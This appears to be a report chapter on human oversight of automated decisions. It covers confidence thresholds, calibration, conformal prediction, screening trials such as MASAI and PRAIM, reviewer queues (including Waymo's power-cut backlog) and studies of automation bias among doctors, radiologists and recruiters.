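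| For the conditions in question | Treatment decisions that were correct | Needed treatments that clinicians missed |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% |
| AI's predictions shown | 50% | 41% |
| AI's predictions withheld | 55% | 42% |

Withholding wrong predictions was better than showing them, but the clinicians still missed more treatments than they did without any AI. They may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though each of them had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. The rate of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by only 2 among those who had, but the study was too small to test that difference properly.

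A benefits system could create the same problem if it calculated a family's basic award but left the disability supplement to the caseworker, because the blank supplement field might look like a zero.

### Fewer errors or fewer reviews

Raising the threshold makes the automated decisions more accurate but leaves fewer of them. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) describes this with an accuracy–coverage curve, which plots the accuracy of the automated decisions against their share of all cases.

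Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases and its scores are exactly right. It gives 600 cases a score of 99%, 200 a score of 97%, 100 a score of 90%, 60 a score of 80% and 40 a score of 60%. It will make 50 errors. The table uses the same costs as before and assumes, optimistically, that reviewers get 4% of cases wrong however hard the cases are.

| Threshold | Automated cases | Errors in automated cases | Reviews | Errors by reviewers | All errors | Total cost |
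|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: automate everything | 1,000 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | €100,000 |
| 70% | 960 | 34 | 40 | 1.6 | 35.6 | €72,000 |
| 85% | 900 | 22 | 100 | 4 | 26 | €54,000 |
| 95% | 800 | 12 | 200 | 8 | 20 | €44,000 |
| 98% | 600 | 6 | 400 | 16 | 22 | €52,000 |
| Review everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 40 | 40 | €100,000 |

The cheapest threshold is 95%, as the formula predicts. Raising it to 98% lowers the error rate on automated decisions from 1.5% to 1.0%, but increases total errors because reviewers now handle cases on which the system was more reliable than they are. A provider can therefore advertise 99% accuracy on automated decisions by automating very few cases. That figure is meaningful only alongside the share of cases automated and the results for the rest.

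A deployer may not have enough staff to use the best threshold. If this one had staff for only 100 reviews, it would have to set the threshold at 85% and accept 26 errors. Bondi and colleagues set their thresholds in a similar way, by looking for the most accurate system that deferred no more than a set share of photographs. They chose a deferral rate of 1%, which they estimated would cut the human work from 302 hours a month to about 3.

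### When a score of 97% means 92%

All these calculations rely on calibration, the match between confidence scores and how often outputs with those scores are right. In a well-calibrated system, about 97 of every 100 outputs with a score of 97% are correct.

Suppose that only 92 of every 100 outputs with 97% confidence are correct. The system accepts these outputs without review because 97% is above the 95% threshold. But the expected cost of accepting each one is €160, not the €60 implied by 97% confidence, and a review would have cost €100, so the system should have escalated all of them. Among 1,000 such outputs, there would be 80 errors where the deployer expected 30.

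Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are right. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are significantly off. They proposed a separate threshold for each type of output. Calibration matters most around the threshold. If outputs with a score of 99% are right only 97% of the time, letting them stand is still the right choice.

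To measure calibration, testers group outputs by score and compare each group's average score with the share of its outputs that were correct. A common summary is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between these two figures, weighted by the number of outputs in each group. If 600 outputs score 97% and are right 92% of the time, and 400 score 80% and are right 78% of the time, the gaps are 5 and 2 points and the weighted average is 3.8 points. This figure does not show whether the scores are too high or too low, and it depends on how the testers divide the outputs into groups.

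The Brier score avoids the grouping. For each output, testers take the difference between the confidence score and the result, counting 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and square it. The Brier score is the average of these squares. At 97% confidence, the square is 0.94 for a wrong answer and less than 0.001 for a right one. A system gets the lowest expected Brier score by reporting its true probability of being right. The Brier score also depends on how accurate the system is, so it does not measure calibration alone.

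Small samples can easily mislead testers. If a group of outputs is really 92% correct, testers who check 100 of them have an 18% chance of finding five errors or fewer and concluding that the group meets the 95% threshold. A deployer that checks only escalated cases also learns nothing about how reliable the high scores are, so it has to review a random sample of the outputs that were not escalated to find out whether they were correct.

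If the scores are wrong in a consistent way, the provider can correct them, for example by relabelling outputs scored at 97% as 92%. This works as long as answers with higher scores are still more likely to be correct.

### Training a system to defer

Providers usually add a threshold after training a model. In an approach called learning to defer, the model is instead trained on both the correct answers and the reviewers' past decisions, and it answers or defers depending on whether it or the reviewer is more likely to be right. Madras and colleagues proved that the older method is a special case of learning to defer that assumes the reviewer is equally good at every case.

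Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the model's possible outputs and train it together with the others. They explain why comparing separate confidence scores for the model and the expert can fail. If the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases, a simple model trained without regard to the expert will still be fitted to both groups, and may do badly on both. A model trained with the option to defer can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one better.

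Mozannar and Sontag's method is mathematically guaranteed to be consistent, which means that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training leads to the best possible division of work. The guarantee does not cover a system trained on a few thousand files. The provider also needs reviewers' decisions on cases with known answers, and the trained system may no longer fit when the reviewers change. Madras and colleagues suggest training on decisions from many people, since reviewers tend to share some habits, but they tested their method with partly simulated decision-makers.

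### Sets of answers instead of one score

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers rather than a single answer with a score. The provider chooses how often the set must contain the right answer, say 95% of the time, and uses past cases to work out how large the sets have to be.

Suppose the provider has 999 past cases with known answers that the model did not train on. For each case, the provider records the probability the model gave to the correct answer, then ranks these probabilities from highest to lowest. If the 950th is 12%, the system forms a set for each new case from every answer the model gives a probability of at least 12%. If the probabilities for a new case are 90%, 7% and 3%, the set contains one answer, and that answer can stand. If they are 70%, 25% and 5%, the set contains two answers, and the system escalates the case to a person.

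The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, as long as new cases come from the same source as the past ones. But it applies only to the average over all cases. If 50 of 1,000 sets miss the right answer, all 50 could be among the 400 sets that contain a single answer and are therefore decided automatically. The automated decisions would then have an error rate of 12.5%, even though 95% of all sets contained the right answer.

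People also have to turn a set into a decision. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports evidence that people can use the sets well, and describes a design by Straitouri and colleagues in which experts may choose only from the set. That design would be hard to reconcile with Article 14(4)(d), because an overseer who cannot choose an answer outside the set cannot fully override the system. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that research in this field has prioritized the guarantee over other things decision-makers may want, such as less costly decisions.

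### How sure language models are

A language model that reads benefit applications or CVs does not automatically come with a usable confidence score. Developers can obtain one in three ways:

- **Token probabilities.** The model generates text in small pieces called tokens and calculates a probability for each. These probabilities partly reflect wording, so "€300" and "300 euros" compete with each other even though they mean the same. Many commercial providers do not disclose them.
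- **Stated confidence.** The developer asks the model how sure it is. This is cheap and works with any model, but the number is itself generated text.
- **Agreement across samples.** The developer asks the same question several times. If nine of ten answers agree, the score is 90%. This costs ten times as much, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will score 100%.

Most recent tests use models' stated confidence, which tends to be too high. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from the 2024–25 generation on six sets of questions. On average the models reported 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

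The models were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. Overconfidence on hard questions is a problem for escalation, because hard cases most need to fall below the threshold. In one task, the models guessed the age at which a person would die and estimated the probability that the guess was close. When "close" meant within a year, their average confidence was 34%, but the true probability was about 10%. Models designed to reason at length did much better on this task, with an average calibration error of 3.7 points, compared with 15 for the others.

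Newer models vary widely in how well their confidence scores predict whether their answers are right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Someone who guesses among four options and always reports 25% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer. Five models did worse than the guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the more recent, scored 0.367. Nearly all its confidence scores were either close to 25% or above 80%. A provider that switches to a cheaper model should therefore test its threshold again.

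A model's confidence scores can be far too high and still be useful for ranking. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of resolving (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*). For the 87 problems in the main analysis, its average estimate was 62%, but it solved only nine, or 10%. Still, it solved three of the eight problems it had rated between 80% and 89%, and only two of the 42 it had rated below 60%. If one picks at random one problem it solved and one it didn't, there is a 71% chance that the solved one had the higher score.

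A mathematician could use those scores to decide which problems to try first, but putting them straight into the cost formula would be a serious mistake.

Exam questions and open conjectures differ greatly from the question of whether overtime counts as regular pay. The general pattern of overconfidence is a good reason to be suspicious of a system's confidence scores, but a provider has to measure calibration on the kind of cases its system will handle.

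### Where thresholds fail

A threshold catches only the errors with confidence scores below it. In the example with 1,000 cases, six errors had a score of 99%, and no threshold in the table would have sent any of them to a reviewer. If those six share a cause, such as a type of payslip that the system misreads, the reviewers may never learn about the problem.

Changes in the data can make confidence scores unreliable without any visible sign. Suppose a new law changes how an agency must count overtime from January. A model trained on older cases may still score its awards at 97%, because the applications look just like last year's. Errors then rise while the number of escalations stays the same. Conformal prediction does not help either, because the new cases no longer come from the same distribution as the old ones.

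A threshold can also treat groups unequally. Suppose 1,000 applicants get a score of 97%, and the system is right for 98% of the 900 who have ordinary jobs but only 88% of the 100 who are self-employed. That makes 970 correct decisions, so the score is calibrated overall. A threshold of 95% escalates none of these applicants, although all the self-employed ones should have gone to a person because the system's accuracy for them is below 95%.

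Jones and colleagues found real examples of this in five datasets of images and texts. Raising the threshold always improved average accuracy, but it often did little for the group the model handled worst. In a language task, letting the model decline half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group, and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. On photographs of faces, accuracy for the worst group fell as the threshold rose, because the model was more often wrong about that group when it was more confident.

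The usual cause was that the model had learned a misleading shortcut. One model for detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays relied on the tubes that doctors use to treat it. It did badly on patients who had the fluid but no tube, the ones most likely to need a diagnosis. When the researchers trained models to be about equally accurate for every group, declining uncertain cases helped them all, but this training requires knowing which group each example belongs to.

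Some scores are not probabilities at all. British police use a face search program that compares a photograph of an unknown person with custody photographs and scores their similarity. Here a high score sends a case to a person: officers see possible matches above the threshold and never see the rest. (The AI Act does not apply in Britain, but the problem would be the same in the EU.)

The National Physical Laboratory tested the program on a database of about 180,000 images (*Facial Recognition Technologies*, 2025). At a threshold of 0.9, it found 91.9% of the people who were in the database and returned no candidates for people who were not. At 0.8, searches for people who were not in the database returned a wrong candidate 0.04% of the time for White subjects, 5.5% for Black subjects and 9.9% for Black women. The risk of a false match at a score of 0.8 therefore varies greatly between groups,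 and the score does not mean an 80% chance that the match is right. The range of scores can also shift with photo quality.

Police chiefs had learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced it. They reversed the decision a month later after forces complained of fewer leads, according to documents seen by Wilding and Boffey (*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*). Under the higher threshold, the share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The figures don't show how many of the lost matches were correct, so we can't tell from them whether the higher threshold was too strict.

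## What happened when confidence-based escalation was put to use

The best evidence on escalation in everyday work comes from breast-cancer screening. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, although more than 99% of the women do not have cancer and radiologists are in short supply. Software that could pick out the scans needing less attention would save much of this work. Researchers can also check its accuracy, because a missed cancer usually causes symptoms or appears at a later screening. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in image-based tasks in breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have run randomised trials.

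### One reader or two

In the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

A risk score estimates how likely a scan is to show cancer, not how likely the software is to be right. A scan with a 1% chance of showing cancer has a low risk score, but the software can be 99% confident in labelling it healthy. In MASAI, every scan was read at least once, and the scans with the highest risk scores got a second reading. These were not necessarily the scans the software was least sure about.

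*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) covers the first 80,033 women in the trial. Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings (46,345 against 83,231) and found 244 cancers, compared with 203 in the other group. The false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. The difference in cancers found just missed statistical significance at that stage, but it was larger in the full trial, at 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women against 5.0, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

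The cancers in the AI group were heavily concentrated at the top of the scale:

| Risk score | Women | Readers per scan | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

MASAI did not test whether the scans in the first row could go unread. Leaving them unread would have saved another 30,000 readings and missed at most six of the 244 cancers, but the six are only those that a single reader found.

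Besides choosing the number of readers, the software showed radiologists the risk score. For scores of 8 to 10, they could also see marks on suspicious areas after a first look without them. They had instructions to recall women in the top 1% for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The trial can't separate the benefit of these aids from the benefit of sending each scan to the right number of readers.

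The main danger of using one reader instead of two is missing more cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues therefore counted interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (January 2026). These are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. Among about 106,000 women, the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the group without AI.

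That is 12% fewer, but the uncertainty ranged from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more, so the trial met its target, but it did not prove that AI-supported reading leads to fewer interval cancers. Screening with AI found a significantly larger share of all cancers, 80.5% against 73.8%, and cleared 98.5% of healthy women, the same as without AI.

A fixed cut-off can select different cases when the setting or software version changes. The developers calibrated the scores so that about a tenth of scans would get each score, but only 7% of the women in the interim analysis got a 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one, and the share of cancers found at screening that scored 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5%. Even with an improvement like this,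 a deployer would need to check how many cases each new version sends to a second reader.

### A "normal" label and a late alert

The German PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), came closer to confidence-based escalation. It followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Software from the company Vara scored each scan from 0 (least suspicious) to 1 (most suspicious) and applied two thresholds. Scans below the lower threshold, 57% of the total, got a "normal" label. Those above the upper threshold, about 1.5%, could trigger an alert. The remaining scans got neither a label nor an alert.

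The number measures suspicion, but it works like a confidence score because the software labels a scan only when the number is above the upper threshold or below the lower one. In PRAIM, the label never replaced a reader, because two radiologists read every scan, including those labelled normal.

The alert appeared only after a radiologist had judged the scan unsuspicious, so the radiologist formed an opinion before seeing it. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts among the 260,739 women in the AI group. They changed their assessment in 1,077 cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and the study ended too early to show how many of those women had cancer. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in scans from the AI group that the software had labeled normal, so that label was wrong at least 20 times.

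After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and recalled slightly fewer women with AI. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so much of the reported advantage depends on the adjustment. PRAIM was not randomised, and radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI viewer. Some used it for the scans labelled normal, then switched to their usual software for the others. This put healthier women in the AI group, and the researchers had to change their analysis plan to correct for it. They tested the correction in several ways and got similar results.

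Radiologists typically spent 16 seconds on a scan labelled normal and 30 seconds on one without a label. Normal scans may be quicker to read, or the label may have made radiologists look less carefully. The study could not measure reading times without AI, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody had read the scans the software labelled normal, the reading workload would have fallen by 57% and the detection rate would still have been about 17% higher than without AI. PRAIM did not test this arrangement, which is the one most providers have in mind when they set a confidence threshold. The calculation also leaves out any cancer that both the software and the radiologists missed.

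### Earlier tests on stored scans

PRAIM grew out of a simulation in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022). The simulation let an AI model decide the scans it was confident about and used radiologists' original decisions for the others. The table gives the results for two screening sites whose data were not used to develop the model.

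| Who decides | Cancers caught | Healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|
| The AI model alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| The model when confident, otherwise a radiologist | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The model performed worse than the average radiologist overall but better on scans where its confidence was high, so dividing the work between them produced better results than either alone. The gain depended on the thresholds. With a strict setting for alerts, automatically clearing 45% of scans raised the share of cancers caught to 89.6%. Clearing 74% lowered that share to 86.8%, slightly below the share a radiologist caught alone.

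The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every confident output and read the remaining scans as before. It also included only cancers the screening programme had found, so it could not count those both original readers had missed. Vara funded the study and employed several of the researchers.

A second retrospective study tested CoDoC, which learns from past cases when to rely on an AI tool's existing score and when to defer to a clinician (Google DeepMind, 2023). On stored British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual double reading without missing more cancers, and clinicians would have read only the cases it deferred. Google DeepMind calls the settings hypothetical, and the results did not affect any patient's care.

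On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, CoDoC improved on three of five commercial AI tools, but for the other two, no rule for deferring cases could have made a significant difference. Escalation helps only if the confidence score can separate the cases the AI handles better from those the clinician handles better, and some tools' scores can't do this.

### What reviewers do with an escalated case

Simulations like these usually assume that people decide escalated cases as they would without AI. Bondi and colleagues tested that assumption in their Serengeti photograph experiment. Each participant judged 80 photographs that the system had deferred, 20 under each of four displays: no information, a notice that the AI had deferred, the AI's prediction, and both.

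The notice alone gave the best results, as the previous section described. The predictions did harm because seeing only a wrong one lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points, to 42%, which is worse than guessing, while seeing only a correct one raised it by 5. Correct predictions helped less because participants already tended to agree with the AI when it was right. Participants also followed the AI more often when they were unsure, and people are likely to be unsure about many of the cases a system escalates.

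This suggests telling reviewers that the system has escalated a case but hiding its answer until they have recorded their own. PRAIM's alert uses the same order, which still lets the overseer see and interpret the output.

The main follow-up, by Jabbour and colleagues, makes the advice less certain. Clinicians saw the AI's predictions for some conditions and a notice of deferral for others, so the study was not a replication. Missed treatments stayed high, as described earlier. Unnecessary treatments had risen from 40% to 55% when clinicians saw wrong predictions, but returned to 41% with deferral. However, the researchers used the correct diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide. A real system would have only its confidence scores to choose by, so it would hide some correct predictions and show some wrong ones.

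Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific results will hold for other data, uses or levels of expertise, so a provider should test the wording of its escalation notice on people who do the job.

### The queue

Even with a perfect threshold, the deployer needs enough people to review the escalated cases. Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases a day and escalates 12% of them, and each review takes 5 minutes. That makes 1,200 reviews and 100 hours of work a day. If each reviewer spends 7 hours a day on reviews, the deployer needs 15 people.

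In the previous section's example of 1,000 cases, raising the threshold from 85% to 95% doubled the escalation rate. A new form or an unfamiliar type of document could also double it overnight.

| | 12% escalated | 24% escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews per day | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| Hours of work per day | 100 | 200 |
| Reviewers needed | 15 | 29 |
| Backlog after five days with 15 reviewers | None | 5,700 cases |
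| Time per case if 15 reviewers must finish each day | 5 min 15 s | About 2 min 40 s |

Fifteen reviewers can handle 1,260 cases a day, only 60 more than they normally receive. If the daily number of cases doubles for five days and then returns to normal, they will need another 95 working days to clear the backlog. Their manager will probably not wait that long, and the quicker remedies are to halve the time per case or lower the threshold. Both weaken oversight without any change to the written procedure.

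The calculation also assumes that cases arrive evenly. A deployer that staffs for the daily average will have a queue every busy morning, and if three of the 15 reviewers were absent, 192 cases would go unread each day even at the normal rate.

### When every car asks at once

The driverless taxi company Waymo ran into this problem on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go, then wait for an answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some delayed responses added to the congestion.

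According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's regulator, some traffic signals failed around noon without causing its cars notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above usual and response times lengthened. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without outside help. Traffic jams and other drivers caused some of these stops, so not all were at dark signals. In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself.

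Staff had to retrieve the others. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reported at least 63 manual retrievals and said Waymo cars had delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. One was the fire at the electricity substation that had caused the power cut.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Those figures are from February 2026, so the ratio on the day of the power cut may have differed. Such a ratio can work well when cars need help at different times and for unrelated reasons. During the power cut, hundreds of cars needed help for the same reason within a few hours. Waymo's fast connection to its remote staff doesn't help when all of them are busy.

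Outsiders can't easily judge how much spare capacity such a service needs. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that seven driverless-vehicle companies, including Waymo, answered a US senator's questions about remote staff, but none disclosed how often those staff intervene. Koopman, who wrote the Cruise analysis, told Fortune (2025) that the episode was a failure of operational management, not software. That seems right for the individual cars, since each did what its designers intended, but making every car wait for a person was also a design choice.

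Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, which helps people respond sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as having a power cut, so that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", a Waymo director told city leaders (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This removes the human check in the situation that had overwhelmed it, which is reasonable if remote staff nearly always confirmed what the car was about to do. In its account of the outage, Waymo did not say how often they did.

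A benefits agency could face a similar surge if a large employer changed the layout of its payslips and the system's confidence dropped on thousands of applications in the same morning. The agency needs an alarm on the escalation rate, extra reviewers on call, and a rule for cases that nobody reaches in time. Leaving those cases in the queue can be unsafe, just as leaving a car stopped in the middle of a junction can be. For a family already receiving support, the rule could be to continue the existing payment until someone has read the file.

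### How far the screening results carry over

None of these screening studies concerns recruitment, credit, benefits or border control, so a provider in those fields who relies on them is arguing by analogy. MASAI is strong evidence that an organisation can give less human attention to low-risk cases and more to high-risk ones without losing accuracy, provided the score sorts the cases well. It is much weaker evidence for giving some cases no human attention, because neither MASAI nor PRAIM tested this.

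Mistakes are also easier to discover in medicine than in lending, hiring or benefits decisions. A biopsy can confirm a cancer, and the MASAI trial used two years of follow-up to count the cancers that screening had missed. A bank learns whether the people it lends to repay, but not whether those it refused would have. An employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have performed. Benefits decisions have a correct answer in law, but an agency may learn of an error only if the family appeals, and a family that doesn't know what it is entitled to has little reason to appeal. Systems in these three fields can therefore look more accurate than they are.

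The radiologists in MASAI were also far more experienced than a newly hired caseworker with five minutes per file. Of the 16 radiologists, 14 had more than five years' experience in breast imaging and 12 read at least 5,000 scans a year. Only those with more than two years' experience could read scans alone. Lång and colleagues warn that the results depend on the radiologists who took part and might not hold for less experienced readers.

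Screening also has an unusually large share of easy cases. Three-quarters of the women in MASAI's AI group had scores from 1 to 7, and radiologists found one cancer per 5,000 of these women. A recruitment system ranking 100 qualified applicants for three jobs may have no comparable group it can safely set aside. When a radiologist recalls a healthy woman by mistake, further tests normally correct the error, whereas a rejected job applicant usually gets no second assessment.

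A benefits agency could reasonably use MASAI to justify having one caseworker read routine files and two read risky ones. Before leaving any files unread, it should run its own trial. It could randomly assign files to full review or score-based escalation, then have experienced caseworkers reassess a sample from each group without knowing which group a file came from. Their judgement would take the place of the biopsy. If two of them often disagreed about the same file, the agency would learn that it has no firm standard for measuring the system's errors.

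## How well people catch the errors of AI systems

Override buttons, approval steps and escalation thresholds rely on a person noticing that an output is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* recounts that researchers first described automation bias in aviation. Researchers have since tested doctors, recruiters and bankers who work with AI.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, the overseer acts on a wrong output, for example when a benefits system wrongly counts a student grant as income and the caseworker cuts the award to match. In an error of omission, the overseer misses something because the system missed it, for example when the system fails to flag a forged payslip and the caseworker therefore never opens it. Errors of omission are harder to design against because nothing on the screen prompts the overseer to check.

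People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct outputs, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. An overseer who overrides everything will catch every error but also reject every correct output, so the number of errors caught is a poor measure of oversight by itself.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for findings in breast images. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

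| Experience | Radiologists | Scans rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Scans rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group of radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, misread more than half of the mammograms for which the AI made a wrong suggestion, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

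The experiment has two weaknesses as a guide to practice. The radiologists saw a suggestion with every scan, so the experiment can't show how they would have rated the same scans unaided. The suggestions were also wrong 30% of the time, probably far more often than a hospital would tolerate.

A more reliable system would make the problem harder to see. If the least experienced group read 1,000 scans with a system that was right 95% of the time, and their success rates stayed the same as in the table, they would rate about 767 scans correctly, or 77%, three points less than with a flawless system. A manager checking overall accuracy would see little wrong, even though the radiologists had corrected only ten of the system's 50 wrong suggestions.

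*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment that did also test readers without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 for the same scans without AI. The count for moderately experienced readers fell from 18 without AI to 14 with it, and for very experienced readers it was 19 both times. Nine readers are too few to show that experience fully protects readers from being misled by AI, and Dratsch and colleagues' results suggest that it doesn't.

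Both experiments are mainly about errors of commission. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, from a radiology news site, covers one on errors of omission. The median share of cancers that radiologists found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was nothing to find. The radiologists also looked at these cases less often and for less time. This suggests that they missed many of the cancers because they did not look properly, rather than because they looked and then deferred to the AI. If so, telling overseers that they may disagree with the system will not help much.

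These findings are consistent with the screening studies in the previous section, where radiologists with AI found more cancers than those without. A good system can help people find more cancers overall while making them worse at catching the system's own mistakes.

### Doctors and language models

Language models give advice in fluent prose, which might make a wrong answer more convincing than a wrong numerical score. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

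The doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. That gap is averaged over all six cases, so if the sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases that contained them. Using the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

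Cardiologists did better in a trial of a medical language model called AMIE. They reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented content) in 6.5% of its responses. According to *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists overseeing the model usually identified the hallucinations, and the combination led to fewer errors overall. The 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it may leave out hallucinations they missed.

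The type of error may explain part of the difference. Some of AMIE's hallucinations were statements a doctor could check against the file, such as an assumption about the patient's sex or a feature the heart scan report did not mention. A plausible but wrong diagnosis takes much more work to refute. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites evidence that people defer to an AI system more when its output is harder to verify. A benefits caseworker is therefore more likely to catch a wrong date of birth than a wrong judgement about whether two people live as a couple.

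### Recruiters and bankers with a discriminatory system

Medical cases usually have a right answer, but hiring and lending also raise the question of whether an overseer will stop a system from discriminating. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

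The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, to measure how they would do as employees. They also received money to invest and decided how much to return, to measure how they would do as borrowers. The researchers then trained two kinds of model to predict the results. The "generic" models took gender and nationality into account, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left both out.

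Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times. About a third worked alone, a third with a fair model and a third with a generic one. Those with a model saw its grade for each applicant and how each characteristic had contributed to that grade. The researchers told the users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals who received the warning were no less likely to follow their model's advice than those who used the fair model. Neither group followed the advice closely. Even when one applicant's grade was two steps higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned significantly more by always doing so.

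The advice still changed who got the job or the loan. Without AI advice, professionals tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair model, they still favoured Germans but no longer favoured women. With the generic model, they favoured men and Germans. Their stated preferences influenced their decisions as much with a model as without one.

Gaudeul and colleagues describe the overall result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. That is accurate for how often people followed the advice, but it could mislead someone deciding whether oversight works, because low reliance on a system does not prove that its overseers are catching its errors. These overseers rejected a great deal of good advice and still let the discrimination through.

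The incentives probably made discrimination more likely. The professionals earned more when their chosen applicants performed well, and in the researchers' tests the generic models were more accurate than the fair ones, at about 91% against 85%. Overseers therefore gained nothing by correcting the discrimination. Real recruiters may face similar incentives. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

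### Does adding a person improve the result?

Experiments vary so much in their results that a reader can find one to support almost any view. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large difference. But they did worse than the better of the two working alone, whether that was the person or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations. This loss was slightly larger, at 0.27, in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as they do in most Annex III decisions, such as whether to grant a loan.

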